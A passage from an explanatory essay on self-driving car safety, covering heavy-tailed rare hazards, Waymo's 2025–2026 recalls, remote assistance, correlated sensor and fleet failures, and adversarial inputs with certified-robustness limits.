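Phantom braking gives some indirect evidence that real errors persist across frames. Drivers described slowing that lasted one to three seconds, and an error confined to one frame would hardly take 10 to 20 mph off a car's speed. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road, which would last across frames too, though NHTSA did not establish that shadows caused the braking.

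The formula treats the correlation as fixed, which is too pessimistic for a moving car. As the car approaches, a shadow stays flat on the road while a solid object rises above it. Software that uses this change between frames can tell the two apart better than software that averages scores across frames. The Uber system in Tempe had more than five seconds of such changes to use, but it seems to have lost much of their value by repeatedly relabeling the woman.

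## Whether unfamiliar situations run out

The Uber system in Tempe made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Engineers can fix a gap like that once they know about it, and optimists expect them to keep doing so until few gaps remain. How well that works depends on whether most errors come from a manageable number of situations or from situations so rare that no engineer has encountered them yet.

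Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, expects rare situations to dominate. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he argued that surprises on the road may have a heavy tail, meaning that very many individually rare events together make up a large share of all surprises. If so, a "simplistic drive/fail/fix" process might never make the cars acceptably safe.

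Some surprises are strange objects, but many are unusual versions or combinations of ordinary ones. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi following a long bus with a pivot in the middle. The software tracked the front half of the bus but ignored the back half, and the robotaxi drove into the back half. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (Koopman, 2026) describes a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole stands in the ground, a car should stop and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole up, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may have few pictures that show this difference.

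### Same failure rate, different prospects

In two hypothetical places, cars initially meet an unfamiliar hazard once every 1,000 miles. One place has 1,000 kinds of hazard, each of which turns up once per million miles. The other has 100,000 kinds, each of which turns up once per 100 million miles. Engineers in both places fix every kind of hazard the first time a car meets it, and the fix always works.

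If a hazard turns up p times per mile on average, the chance that no car has met it after m miles is e^(−pm). After 10 million miles, that chance is about 0.005% for each hazard in the first of the two places and about 90% for each hazard in the second.

| | 1,000 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises at the start | One per 1,000 miles | One per 1,000 miles |
| Kinds fixed after 10 million miles | Practically all | About 9,500 |
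| Share of the risk left | 0.005% | 90% |
| Surprises from then on | One per 22 million miles | One per 1,105 miles |

The engineers with 100,000 kinds of hazard have made nearly ten times as many fixes, but those fixes have made little difference. Koopman used a similar contrast in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a 2018 talk at a NASA workshop. In that example, test cars drive a billion miles and start out meeting one surprise per million miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, the cars meet each kind about ten times. If there are 100,000 kinds, the cars meet only 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

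A large fleet may still be able to manage a tail that is too heavy for a test program. If there are 100,000 kinds of surprise and each occurs about once per 100 million miles, it takes 230 million miles to cut the risk of meeting a new kind tenfold. Waymo's robotaxis had driven about 220 million miles by March 2026. But by then they would have met almost 89,000 different kinds of surprise, all on public roads.

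### When some hazards are much rarer than others

Real hazards are not all equally rare. A more realistic assumption is a power law, in which the k-th most common kind of hazard occurs at a rate proportional to 1/k^s, for some s above 1. After m miles, cars have met most of the kinds that turn up more often than once in m miles. The number of those kinds grows as m^(1/s), and the risk from all the remaining kinds shrinks roughly as

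unseen share ∝ m^(−(1 − 1/s))

This curve has the same form as a scaling law, with 1 − 1/s as its steepness.

| s | Unseen share falls as | Miles needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | m^(−0.5) | 100 times as many |
| 1.5 | m^(−0.33) | 1,000 times as many |
| 1.25 | m^(−0.2) | 100,000 times as many |

The online essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* claims that "long tails cannot be handled by iterative improvement". That is too strong for this model, because the unseen share approaches zero for any s above 1 if every fix works. But getting close to zero may take more miles than a company will ever drive.

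Fleet growth can also hide this progress. If s is 2, a fleet that has driven 100 times as many miles as before encounters new surprises a tenth as often per mile. But the yearly total of new surprises still rises if the fleet's yearly mileage has grown more than tenfold.

Nobody has measured s for road hazards. The nearest evidence is in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which compared the actual acceleration of human-driven and automated vehicles with a model's predictions, using recordings from the United States, Europe and China. Prediction errors of more than five standard deviations were on average about 71,000 times as common as a bell curve implies, while a power law came close to the right number. Against a standard bell curve, that ratio would put about 4% of readings beyond five standard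 deviations, so the model may have predicted too narrow a spread. The study also measured how abruptly vehicles move, not how many kinds of hazard exist, so it makes a heavy tail of hazards more plausible but doesn't show how heavy that tail is.

### Estimating the risk from hazards nobody has met

Engineers can estimate the unseen share without knowing how many kinds of hazard there are. The method is called Good–Turing estimation, after the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and Alan Turing, whom he credited with the idea. It uses the kinds that have turned up exactly once:

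unseen share ≈ n₁ / N

Here n₁ is the number of kinds of surprise seen once, and N is the total number of surprises, including repeats. If most surprises are repeats, the cars have probably encountered most kinds already, but if nearly every surprise is the first of its kind, there must be many more they haven't encountered.

In both imagined places, cars run into about 10,000 hazards in 10 million miles. With 1,000 kinds of hazard, each appears about ten times, and the expected number that appear exactly once is 0.45. The estimate is therefore 0.45/10,000, or 0.005%. With 100,000 kinds, about 9,050 appear exactly once, so the estimate is 9,050/10,000, or about 90%. Both estimates agree with the true shares in the table.

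To use the method, a company has to keep counting a hazard after its software has learned to handle it. Otherwise, every kind of hazard that engineers fix after one encounter would be counted only once, and the estimate would be far too high. The result also depends on how engineers sort hazards into kinds. If they log each freeway lane closure separately, because the cones and signs always differ a little, almost every kind appears once and nearly all the risk seems to come from hazards not yet seen. If they log every closure as "construction zone", the category soon looks familiar, even if the software fails at the next closure.

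The estimate also assumes that future miles resemble past ones. A company that moves from Phoenix to a snowy city has to start counting again. And surprises tend to come in clusters. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) mentions blizzards, wildfires and pedestrians in Halloween costumes. Any of these can affect many cars on the same day, so a fix that arrives the next morning is too late for most of them.

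### Waymo and school buses

Waymo's recent recalls partly test whether fixing surprises one by one works. Three faults have led to repeated repairs or restrictions since late 2025. For each, it matters whether the car failed to detect something, detected it but misinterpreted it, or interpreted it correctly but planned badly.

In September 2025, Waymo's cars began to drive past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that the cars had stopped or were stopping for the bus, but moved on when the software calculated that they might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. So the cars saw the buses, and the failure was in prediction and planning. Waymo traced the fault to a software release of 20 August, which had changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Koopman, Kane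 and Black argue that because an update can create new faults, a company that relied on road testing alone would have to start counting miles again from zero after every fix.

Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, but violations continued. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that the Austin school district had counted 24 violations in all by mid-January 2026, including one on 12 January.

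The January incident had a different cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its software sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The software was uncertain how to interpret the scene, which is a problem of understanding, and a person gave it the wrong answer. The November correction addressed cars that moved off to avoid blocking a bus, so it would not have helped.

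The school district also tried to help train the cars to stop. It didn't work, according to the headline of a March 2026 Wired report that Koopman cites. He speculates that the reason is end-to-end learning, in which one network learns the whole task from sensor data to driving. Such a network can learn sophisticated behavior with less engineering, but it may be hard to find training examples that remove a bad behavior.

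On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the fault, because most of the incidents came after the correction. In Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. Later corrections may therefore have ended the problem, but the period without citations includes the summer vacation, and police can cite a car only if somebody records the violation.

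### Floods and freeway construction

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road in San Antonio with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), but the car only slowed and kept going. The flood swept it away, The Washington Times (2026) reports. The software may have misjudged the depth, but it had detected the hazard, so the clearer fault was the plan to drive on.

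Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. When it filed the recall of up to 3,791 vehicles in May, it was still working on a permanent remedy. Later that month, two of its cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm despite the initial restrictions, and the company suspended service in six cities in Texas, Georgia and Tennessee, according to Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*.

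Perception errors played a larger part in freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars did not recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. These were perception errors because the car's description of the road was wrong, whether the software missed the signs or misread them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognize the zone or may have given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The second would be a planning error.

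Waymo stopped driving on freeways, recalled 3,871 vehicles and began installing new software on 16 June. The update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Freeway rides resumed from 25 June.

Despite the fix, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on US 101 near Burlingame, California, on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that on 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market, according to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The company said that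 nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the recent construction zone incidents.

### What the recalls can tell us about the tail

School buses, floods and roadworks are not unusual. Koopman would still call these failures edge cases, because he defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. He adds that if a car with no equipment defect makes a mistake, it has by definition encountered an edge case. But if every such mistake counts as an edge case, these mistakes cannot be evidence that rare situations cause most of the risk.

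The recalls count against the assumption that every fix works. Suppose each fix works only half the time, and engineers try again whenever the hazard recurs. Then even with just 1,000 kinds of hazard, surprises after 10 million miles would come once every 150,000 miles instead of once every 22 million. The recalls also show that one gap can affect many cars before anyone closes it: five in Phoenix on 19 April, seven in the Bay Area on 18 May and three near Burlingame on 5 November.

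Recalls are a poor guide to one-off hazards, though. Koopman and Widen note that NHTSA typically looks for a pattern of incidents that it can link to a defect. A hazard that has occurred only once forms no pattern, so recalls would mostly involve familiar situations even if unfamiliar ones made up most of the risk. No one has published how many school buses and construction zones the cars handled correctly, either. These failures caused no reported injuries, so they are also weak evidence about Waymo's overall crash rate.

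### Looking for surprises before they happen

Engineers can run millions of situations overnight in simulation, where crashes do no harm, instead of waiting for a car to meet each hazard on the road. But Koopman objected in his 2018 talk that simulation "only tests things you have thought of".

A computer can do some of the searching for situations in which a system fails. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) proposed deliberately looking for scenarios that make a trained system fail, then estimating how likely failure is. With random testing, engineers need about 30 million trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure happens in fewer than one in 10 million situations. If a search makes that failure turn up 1,000 times as often, and the engineers know that factor, they need only about 30,000 trials.

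Such a search can cover only what the simulator can produce, and a simulator can get even ordinary traffic wrong. The study of acceleration by Chen and colleagues shows that if simulated drivers vary according to a bell curve, they almost never brake or swerve as violently as real drivers sometimes do. Realistic drivers would fix that, but a simulator without floodwater still couldn't test a car on a flooded road.

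Koopman helped develop a partial answer. His team's tool, Hologram, adds a little noise to real video and checks where a perception system starts to fail, without anyone having to label the video first. It can find misses that depend on what surrounds an object. He gave examples in a 2018 talk, including a miss in front of a dark vehicle and a miss of a person next to a light pole. Engineers don't have to think of such combinations in advance, but the cameras must have filmed them.

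### Learning about hazards from elsewhere

A more ambitious reply is that a car can handle a hazard it has never met if its model was trained on examples of that kind of hazard. A large network trained on pictures and text from across the internet has been given examples of floods, cones and school buses before it drives anywhere. In the arithmetic, some kinds of hazard would then cause no surprises, even the first time a car met them.

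This would help most where the tail is heavy. If a pretrained model correctly handles 90% of the kinds of situation it has never met on the road, surprises in the place with 100,000 kinds would fall from one per 1,000 miles to one per 10,000 before anyone fixes anything. But each of the remaining 10,000 kinds would be as rare as before, so fixing them one at a time would be just as slow. Each further tenfold improvement would have to come mainly from a better model.

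Waymo's failures suggest that recognizing objects may be easier than deciding how to respond to them. In the autumn of 2025 the cars recognized the buses well enough to stop for them, and in San Antonio the software detected the water, but in both cases the software then made a poor decision about what to do next. Koopman says that machine learning has no common sense and fakes it unevenly. The unevenness matters more than whether the system is "faking", and engineers could measure it. For example, they could remove every flooded road from a model's driving data and test how well it handles floods using only what it learned elsewhere. Good scores across many such tests would be strong evidence against the heavy-tail argument.

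### Keeping cars out of difficult conditions

Companies can also avoid hazards instead of learning to handle them. A robotaxi that stays off freeways won't encounter a freeway construction zone or any other freeway hazard, including those nobody has thought of. But its trips are longer, and the company gets fewer customers.

But a car can leave its permitted conditions unexpectedly, as when a storm floods the road during a trip. Koopman and Widen point out that a pilot decides whether the weather is fit for flying, while a driverless car has nobody on board to make that kind of decision. The system must therefore recognize when it is leaving its permitted conditions and respond safely if forced out of them at short notice. A map can include planned roadworks and known flood spots but not a newly burst water main.

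Stopping is not always a safe response either. Koopman and Widen cite San Francisco's fire department, which reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its operations. In some incidents of this type, the car stopped because it could not handle the situation, which left it in the way of an emergency crew.

### Asking a person for help

Robotaxi companies already rely on people for many situations their software cannot resolve. A remote assistant looks at the car's camera images and answers a question or suggests what to do. Koopman regards today's robotaxis as hybrids of computer and human, and doubts that they could operate widely without this help. He considers the arrangement reasonable if the car requests help when it needs it, the assistant understands the scene, there is enough time and control to act, and the assistant answers correctly.

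On 12 January in Austin, the car had stopped safely and requested help, but the person who responded gave the wrong answer. Companies can reduce such mistakes with training and by having a second person check risky answers. Getting the car to request help in the first place is harder, because machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. In May 2026, a video appeared to show a Waymo car running a red light in Dallas, and the company said the light was "heavily dimmed", according to the Dallas Observer. If a car misreads a dim red light with high confidence, the misreading won't prompt it to request help.

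A hypothetical example shows how much depends on whether the car asks for help. Suppose a fleet drives 400,000 miles a day and meets a dangerous surprise every 1,000 miles, or 400 a day. The software asks for help with 90% of them, and assistants answer 2% of those requests wrongly. Each day, the cars fail to ask for help with 40 surprises, and assistants give wrong answers on about 7 others. Halving the assistants' error rate would prevent three or four failures a day, while halving the number of missed requests would prevent about 20.

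Engineers could make the software request help more readily, but it would also raise more false alarms. One needless request every 10 miles would give the assistants 40,000 a day, more than 100 for every real one. At a minute each, those would fill over 80 eight-hour shifts. People who almost always find nothing wrong may also start to overlook the rare real hazard.

Remote help also takes time. Koopman estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a complicated scene. A car at 65 mph travels about 580 meters in 20 seconds, so remote help is of little use on a freeway unless the car can first slow down or stop somewhere safe.

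A car does not need to identify a hazard to slow down for it. Koopman describes seeing a person beside the road and a dog in the middle of it, standing on its hind legs. He slowed down because it looked odd, and only then worked out that the dog was straining against a leash he couldn't see, stretched across his path. Software that also slowed down when something looked odd could gain time to look again or contact an assistant. It would still have to notice the oddness, and enough assistants would have to be free. Hundreds of cars may need help at once when a power outage darkens a city's traffic lights.

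## Whether different sensors fail at the same time

A car can carry several kinds of sensor, so one can detect objects that another misses. Suppose a camera and its software miss 1 object in 10,000, and so do a lidar and its software. If these two channels fail independently, both miss only 1 object in 100 million. A car that brakes when either channel detects something could therefore miss far fewer objects than either channel alone, though it would also have more false alarms.

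The sum changes completely if some misses share a cause. If 1% of each channel's misses happen for a reason that affects both, the joint rate is about 1 in a million, a hundred times higher. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give the general approximation

rate at which both miss ≈ ρ·p + p²

where p is each channel's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, roughly the share that have a common cause.

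| Misses with a common cause | Both miss, if each misses 1 in 10,000 | Both miss, if each misses 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1% | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| 50% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200,000 |

Cutting each channel's miss rate tenfold reduces joint misses a hundredfold if the channels fail independently, but only tenfold if the fraction of misses they share stays the same. If engineers eliminate only the misses that were not shared, joint misses stay at 1 in a million even though each channel misses a tenth as often.

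### What makes sensors fail together

Heavy rain can make two sensors miss the same object more often, even if they fail independently in any given weather. Suppose it rains heavily 1% of the time, and each sensor misses 1 object in 200 during heavy rain and 1 in 20,000 otherwise. Each sensor then misses about 1 object in 10,000 overall, but both miss the same object about once in 4 million times, which is 25 times the rate expected if their misses were independent overall. Nearly all of these joint misses happen in heavy rain. A parked van links the misses even more strongly, because it hides a child behind it from both camera and lidar.

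Some shared causes of sensor failure lie inside the car. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) sort the faults of cameras, lidar and radar into hardware, environmental, calibration and software faults, plus combinations of these. They cite research on how temperature disturbs the calibration of lidar and radar, so hot weather might make both slightly inaccurate at the same time. As far as they know, nobody had systematically catalogued how several faults interact.

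Two channels can also learn the same mistake. If engineers collect all their training data in sunny cities, neither channel learns much about snow. If annotators overlook distant pedestrians and both networks train on those labels, both may learn to treat such pedestrians as background.

Separate sensors don't help if the software they share fails. The Uber car in Tempe had cameras, radar and lidar, but one tracking program handled all their detections and kept relabeling the pedestrian. A single planner can also still drive a car into a flooded road that two perception channels have both detected.

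The number of sensors is therefore a poor measure of how much protection they give. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the abilities and failure conditions it covers. MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded* describes camera software that mistook pictures of cyclists on the back of a van for real cyclists. A lidar could correct that error by detecting that the panel is flat. But it cannot tell a red traffic light from a green one, so a car with all three kinds of sensor still depends on its cameras for that.

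### Testing three channels instead of one

Independent channels would also make a system much easier to test. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) based a safety argument on this in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They were working at Mobileye, which made the camera processor in the Williston car. They wanted dangerous perception errors less than once in a billion hours of driving. Demonstrating that directly would take over a billion hours, which they compare to recording 3.3 million cars for a year.

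They proposed building three subsystems separately, each with a different technology, and treating a situation as dangerous if at least two of them report danger. For any two subsystems, they assume that

P(both make the same type of error) ≤ c · P(one does) · P(the other does)

If each subsystem's miss rate and false alarm rate are at most p, the combined system makes a dangerous error of either type with a probability of at most 6cp², where c is 1 if the errors are independent and higher if they tend to coincide. The factor of 6 arises because there are three pairs of subsystems, and each pair could miss the same danger or raise the same false alarm.

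If c is 1, a p of about 1 in 77,000 meets the target. Engineers could then test each subsystem on about 100,000 hours of recorded driving and reuse the same recordings after a software update.

The saving depends on c staying small. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but they expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to detect objects that aren't there, because its light reflects off the droplets. This argument is only partly convincing, because fog also weakens the light returning to the lidar from a distant car, and then both sensors can miss the car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that the lidar's false detections would make the car using it slow down, so any remaining errors would do less harm.

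Better subsystems can make the assumption harder to meet. If 1% of each subsystem's errors share a cause, c is about 100 when p is 1 in 10,000, but about 10,000 when p is 1 in a million. With 1% of errors shared, meeting the target would require a p of about 1 in 60 million, which would take roughly 60 million hours of testing instead of 100,000.

### How often networks make the same mistakes

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between the errors of small networks that classify handwritten letters. When two networks had the same training data, the correlation was 0.71. Training them on separate sets of letters lowered it to 0.58, while changing one network's design made almost no difference. The networks trained on separate sets each got about 10% of letters wrong. At that correlation, both would be wrong on about 6% of letters, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

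Mildly penalizing two networks for making the same mistakes raised their combined accuracy by almost a percentage point. A very strong penalty pushed the correlation between the networks below 0.3, but also cut their average accuracy from 91% to 72%.

Different inputs worked better. The researchers gave five networks views of three-dimensional digits from different angles, as a rough stand-in for different sensors, and the average correlation fell to about 0.25. But the five networks were still all wrong at once on about 3% of digits, about 30 times as many as if their errors were independent.

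These were easy tasks for small networks, and the researchers warn that the results do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar. Real sensors differ more than two views of a digit do, so their errors may coincide less. But larger image models also share many errors. All 66 classifiers in Guo's study failed on the same 204 correctly labeled photographs, each showing a single object. If each classifier had been wrong half the time, independently of the others, practically no photographs would be expected to defeat all 66.

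No comparable measurement for a working car's camera, lidar and radar seems to be public. A company could make a useful start on one with 10 million labeled objects. If each channel missed 1 in 10,000, it would miss about 1,000 of them. If a second channel also missed 1% of those, the two would share about 10 misses, whereas independent channels would probably share none.

But showing with 95% confidence that joint misses are as rare as 1 in 100 million takes about 300 million objects with no joint miss, which is as much data as testing the combined system directly would take. Gottschalk and colleagues find that, in general, proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as the test it was supposed to replace. The labels would also have to come from a source other than the two channels, because otherwise an object that both missed might never be counted.

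Many companies don't keep the channels separate. Waymo (2025) describes a network that fuses camera, lidar and radar inputs over time. Such a network can combine evidence that would be too weak from any one sensor, but engineers have to test it as a single system, so they cannot use Mobileye's shortcut of testing each channel separately.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

In August 2025, Elon Musk wrote that lidar and radar "reduce safety due to sensor contention" and asked which should take precedence if they disagree with the cameras, according to Electrek (2025). He said this was why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways. Briefly's *Elon Musk once said Waymo's robotaxis can't drive on highways* reports that they later began driving on them. Waymo suspended freeway rides in November 2026 after problems in construction zones, but it did not mention conflicting sensors when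 explaining similar incidents in May.

Removing the radar doesn't correct the camera's errors, although two sensors can be worse than one if the software has a bad rule for resolving conflicts between their readings. If the camera misses a stopped truck and the radar detects it, a car with both sensors has a warning that might be false, while a car with only the camera has no warning. Software can also favor different sensors in different situations, relying on the camera for the color of a traffic light and giving the radar more weight in fog.

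The complexity of using several kinds of sensor is a better argument for Tesla's camera-only approach. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars on its sixth-generation car. If each had a 0.1% chance of developing a fault on a given day, about 2.3% of cars would develop a new fault every day. Possenti and colleagues note that fusion methods can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it, so a fault might go unnoticed. A camera-only car has fewer parts to calibrate, but it has no other kind of sensor to rely on when its cameras fail.

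Tesla also claims that cameras already capture enough information for self-driving. According to Crypto News Navigator, Elluswamy told a conference in January 2026 that self-driving is an AI problem, not a sensor problem. His claim is consistent with the physics of sensing in daylight and clear air, but not in dense fog.

According to TechRadar, Waymo co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov accepts that cameras are a reasonable choice for roughly matching human drivers or building an assistance product. Carscoops (2026) quotes him as saying that for anything much safer, "weak sensing just leads to a safety curve that flattens out way too early". In scaling-law terms, he is claiming that cameras alone have a higher error floor.

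Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that when Waymo trained its models, visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with one or more removed. This is the right kind of comparison because it changes the sensors within one company's system, but Axios gives no figures. Dolgov has also described a car whose wipers caught a tree branch that blocked a camera lens. The car used its other sensors to drive itself back to the depot. The incident illustrates redundancy well, but one incident isn't enough to tell how often redundancy prevents a crash.

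Waymo also has a better safety record than Tesla. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, gives the company's own figures for more than 170 million driverless miles through December 2025. By those figures, Waymo's cars had 82% to 92% fewer crashes than average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities, in three categories: airbag deployments, injuries, and serious injuries or worse. DSHR (2026) quotes an estimate by Lambert that Tesla's robotaxis crash about three times as often as human drivers, even with a safety monitor on board. But Waymo and Tesla also differ in software, maps, routes and years of testing, so these records don't show how much of the gap comes from the sensors.

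Tesla's removal of radar in 2021 could have provided a cleaner comparison. Hackaday's *Self-Driving Cars And The Fight Over The Necessity Of Lidar* says that crashes rose significantly afterward, but it cites no data. For a car with no driver, the evidence still favors using several kinds of sensor, because there is a good physical reason to expect a benefit and because Waymo, which has the most extensive driverless record, uses them. Waymo could strengthen its case by running its software on the same recorded drives with and without lidar and radar, and publishing which objects it misses in each case.

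Cost is becoming a weaker objection. Dolgov says that each generation of Waymo's hardware has drastically cut the price, according to Electrek (2026).

### When every car runs the same software

A whole fleet can make the same mistake even if the sensors within each car fail separately. Yoshida reports in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* that a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 stalled hundreds of Waymo robotaxis. Koopman told her that a fleet loses "the independence of every driver reacting differently" and called the result a common-cause failure. The software may have identified the dark traffic lights correctly but failed to plan a way past them, so this may not have been a perception error. But a misreading of the lights could also affect a whole fleet at once.

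Koopman also pointed out that if 98% of 1,000 robotaxis can handle a blackout, 20 cannot. That is an average, and the number in any one blackout depends on how closely the cars' failures are linked. If n cars each have a probability q of failing, and ρ is the correlation between any two cars' failures, then

standard deviation = √(n·q·(1 − q)·(1 + (n − 1)·ρ))

If the failures are independent, the number of stranded cars has a standard deviation of 4.4, so nearly every blackout would strand between 10 and 30. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is 44, so many blackouts would strand hardly any cars and a few would strand more than a hundred. If the cars always fail together, each blackout has a 2% chance of stranding all 1,000 and otherwise strands none. The average is 20 in every case, but a city can tow 20 cars much more easily than hundreds at once while ambulances need the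 same streets.

Shared software also makes a long record less informative about rare events. If 1,000 identical cars drive through one blackout, they test the software at many intersections but in only one blackout. A record of 200 million miles may include very few citywide blackouts and no major earthquake.

Human drivers don't fail independently either, because fog or a low sun can cause many of them to make the same mistake on the same morning. But they differ in eyesight, caution and experience, so a dark intersection that confuses one driver may not confuse another.

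Companies can limit some shared failures by sending an update to a few cars first. This might have limited the effects of the August 2025 release that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses. It would not expose a fault that appears only in a blackout, unless a blackout happened during the trial. Running different software in different cars would help more but take much more work, and separately trained networks can still share many errors.

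Koopman proposes a full-scale emergency drill in San Francisco, like the ones US airports must hold every three years. A drill could expose many robotaxis to the same emergency at once, which ordinary test drives seldom do.

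## Errors that someone causes on purpose

A blackout strands robotaxis by accident, but someone could also make them fail on purpose by finding a scene that their software misreads and setting it up where many of them pass. A scene or image altered to make a system misread it is called an adversarial input.

The error rate on ordinary roads is a poor measure of the danger from deliberate attacks. Suppose software misreads one in a million of the ways a stop sign can look. Cars would hardly ever encounter such a sign by chance, but an attacker who found one could put it at a busy intersection, where every car with that software might misread it. Finding one may not be hard. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with guaranteed stability, explains that harmful alterations take fairly little computation to find, yet rarely occur by chance unless they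 are large.

### Chosen changes and random noise

The pale trailer from the photon-noise example was 2% darker than the sky across 2,400 pixels, which gave a d′ of 98. If additional random noise changed each pixel by about 2%, d′ would fall to 44, and ideal software would still detect the trailer easily because random changes mostly cancel out. But if someone brightened every trailer pixel by 2%, the trailer would match the sky and d′ would be zero.

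That alteration removes the information, so no software could correct for it. Many adversarial images are more puzzling because people can still see the object clearly. Brau and colleagues describe changes, too small to notice on a screen, that make a classifier switch its answer or an object detector miss an object. This happens partly because each layer of a network can amplify a change from the layer before. If each of 20 layers can amplify a change 1.5 times, the whole network could amplify it up to about 3,300 times.

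In most research, the attacker changes the pixels of a digital image after the camera has recorded it. Researchers usually limit the size of the change. A limit, or radius, of 8/255 means that each color value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change by at most 8. To attack a car this way, someone would need access to the data inside it.

Changing a physical object, for example by putting a sticker on a sign, requires no such access. But the altered object has to fool the software from many distances and angles and in changing light. A sticker also changes a few pixels a lot, so a network that resists small changes to all pixels may still misread the sign. Color changes can cause errors too. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites earlier work in which shifts in hue and saturation cut networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, to below 10%.

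### Attacks and proofs

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly and would still label correctly after any change within the limit, ε:

robust accuracy = P(f(x′) = y for every x′ within ε of x)

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, and f(x′) is the classifier's answer for the altered image x′. Researchers can't try every x′. They can attack the classifier and count the images on which every attack fails, but this overstates robust accuracy if the attacks miss a change that would have worked. They can instead count only the images for which they can prove that no allowed change alters a correct answer. This gives certified robust accuracy, which understates robust accuracy when the proof method is too weak to verify some images that no allowed change would affect.

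Brau and colleagues explain a cheap kind of proof. If a network can amplify any change by at most a factor of L, its answer is safe within a distance of

certified radius = lead / (√2 · L)

where the lead is the gap between the scores of the top two classes, and distance is the ordinary straight-line kind. With a lead of 0.5 and an L of 1, the safe radius is 0.35. With an L of 3,300, it is about 0.0001, so engineers have to build networks that keep L small. The proof establishes only that the answer is stable. A network that confidently mistakes a trailer for sky can have a certificate for that too.

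### Why guarantees force some errors

Requiring a stable answer can make errors unavoidable even when the Bayes error is zero. Suppose an object's brightness is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Everything below 0.5 is a trailer, and everything above is sky. A classifier that switches at 0.5 is always right. Suppose its answer must also stay the same, and correct, when the brightness changes by up to 0.05. The classifier then fails on an object at 0.48, because a small change can take the brightness past 0.5, and it fails on everything else between 0.45 and 0.55 for the same reason. Moving the switching point doesn't help, so no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 90%.

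Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, turned this idea into a general limit. They blur the data by letting every image pass its label on to its whole neighborhood, which makes the classes overlap more. The limit is then

highest certified accuracy = 1 − (A + B)

A = ∫ q(x) dx, over the boundary zone

B = ∫ (1 − max q(k | x)) q(x) dx, over everything else

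where q is the blurred distribution and k is a class. The boundary zone contains every image whose neighborhood includes a point where the likeliest class changes. All of these images count as errors, and A is their share of the total. B is the Bayes error that remains outside the zone. In the brightness example, A is 10% and B is zero.

Zhang and Sun calculated the limit for invented two-dimensional data and for two standard image sets.

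| Data | Radius | Bayes error | Highest possible certified accuracy | Best achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moons (two interlocking crescents of points) | 0.15 | 8.5% | 85.7% | 84.2% |
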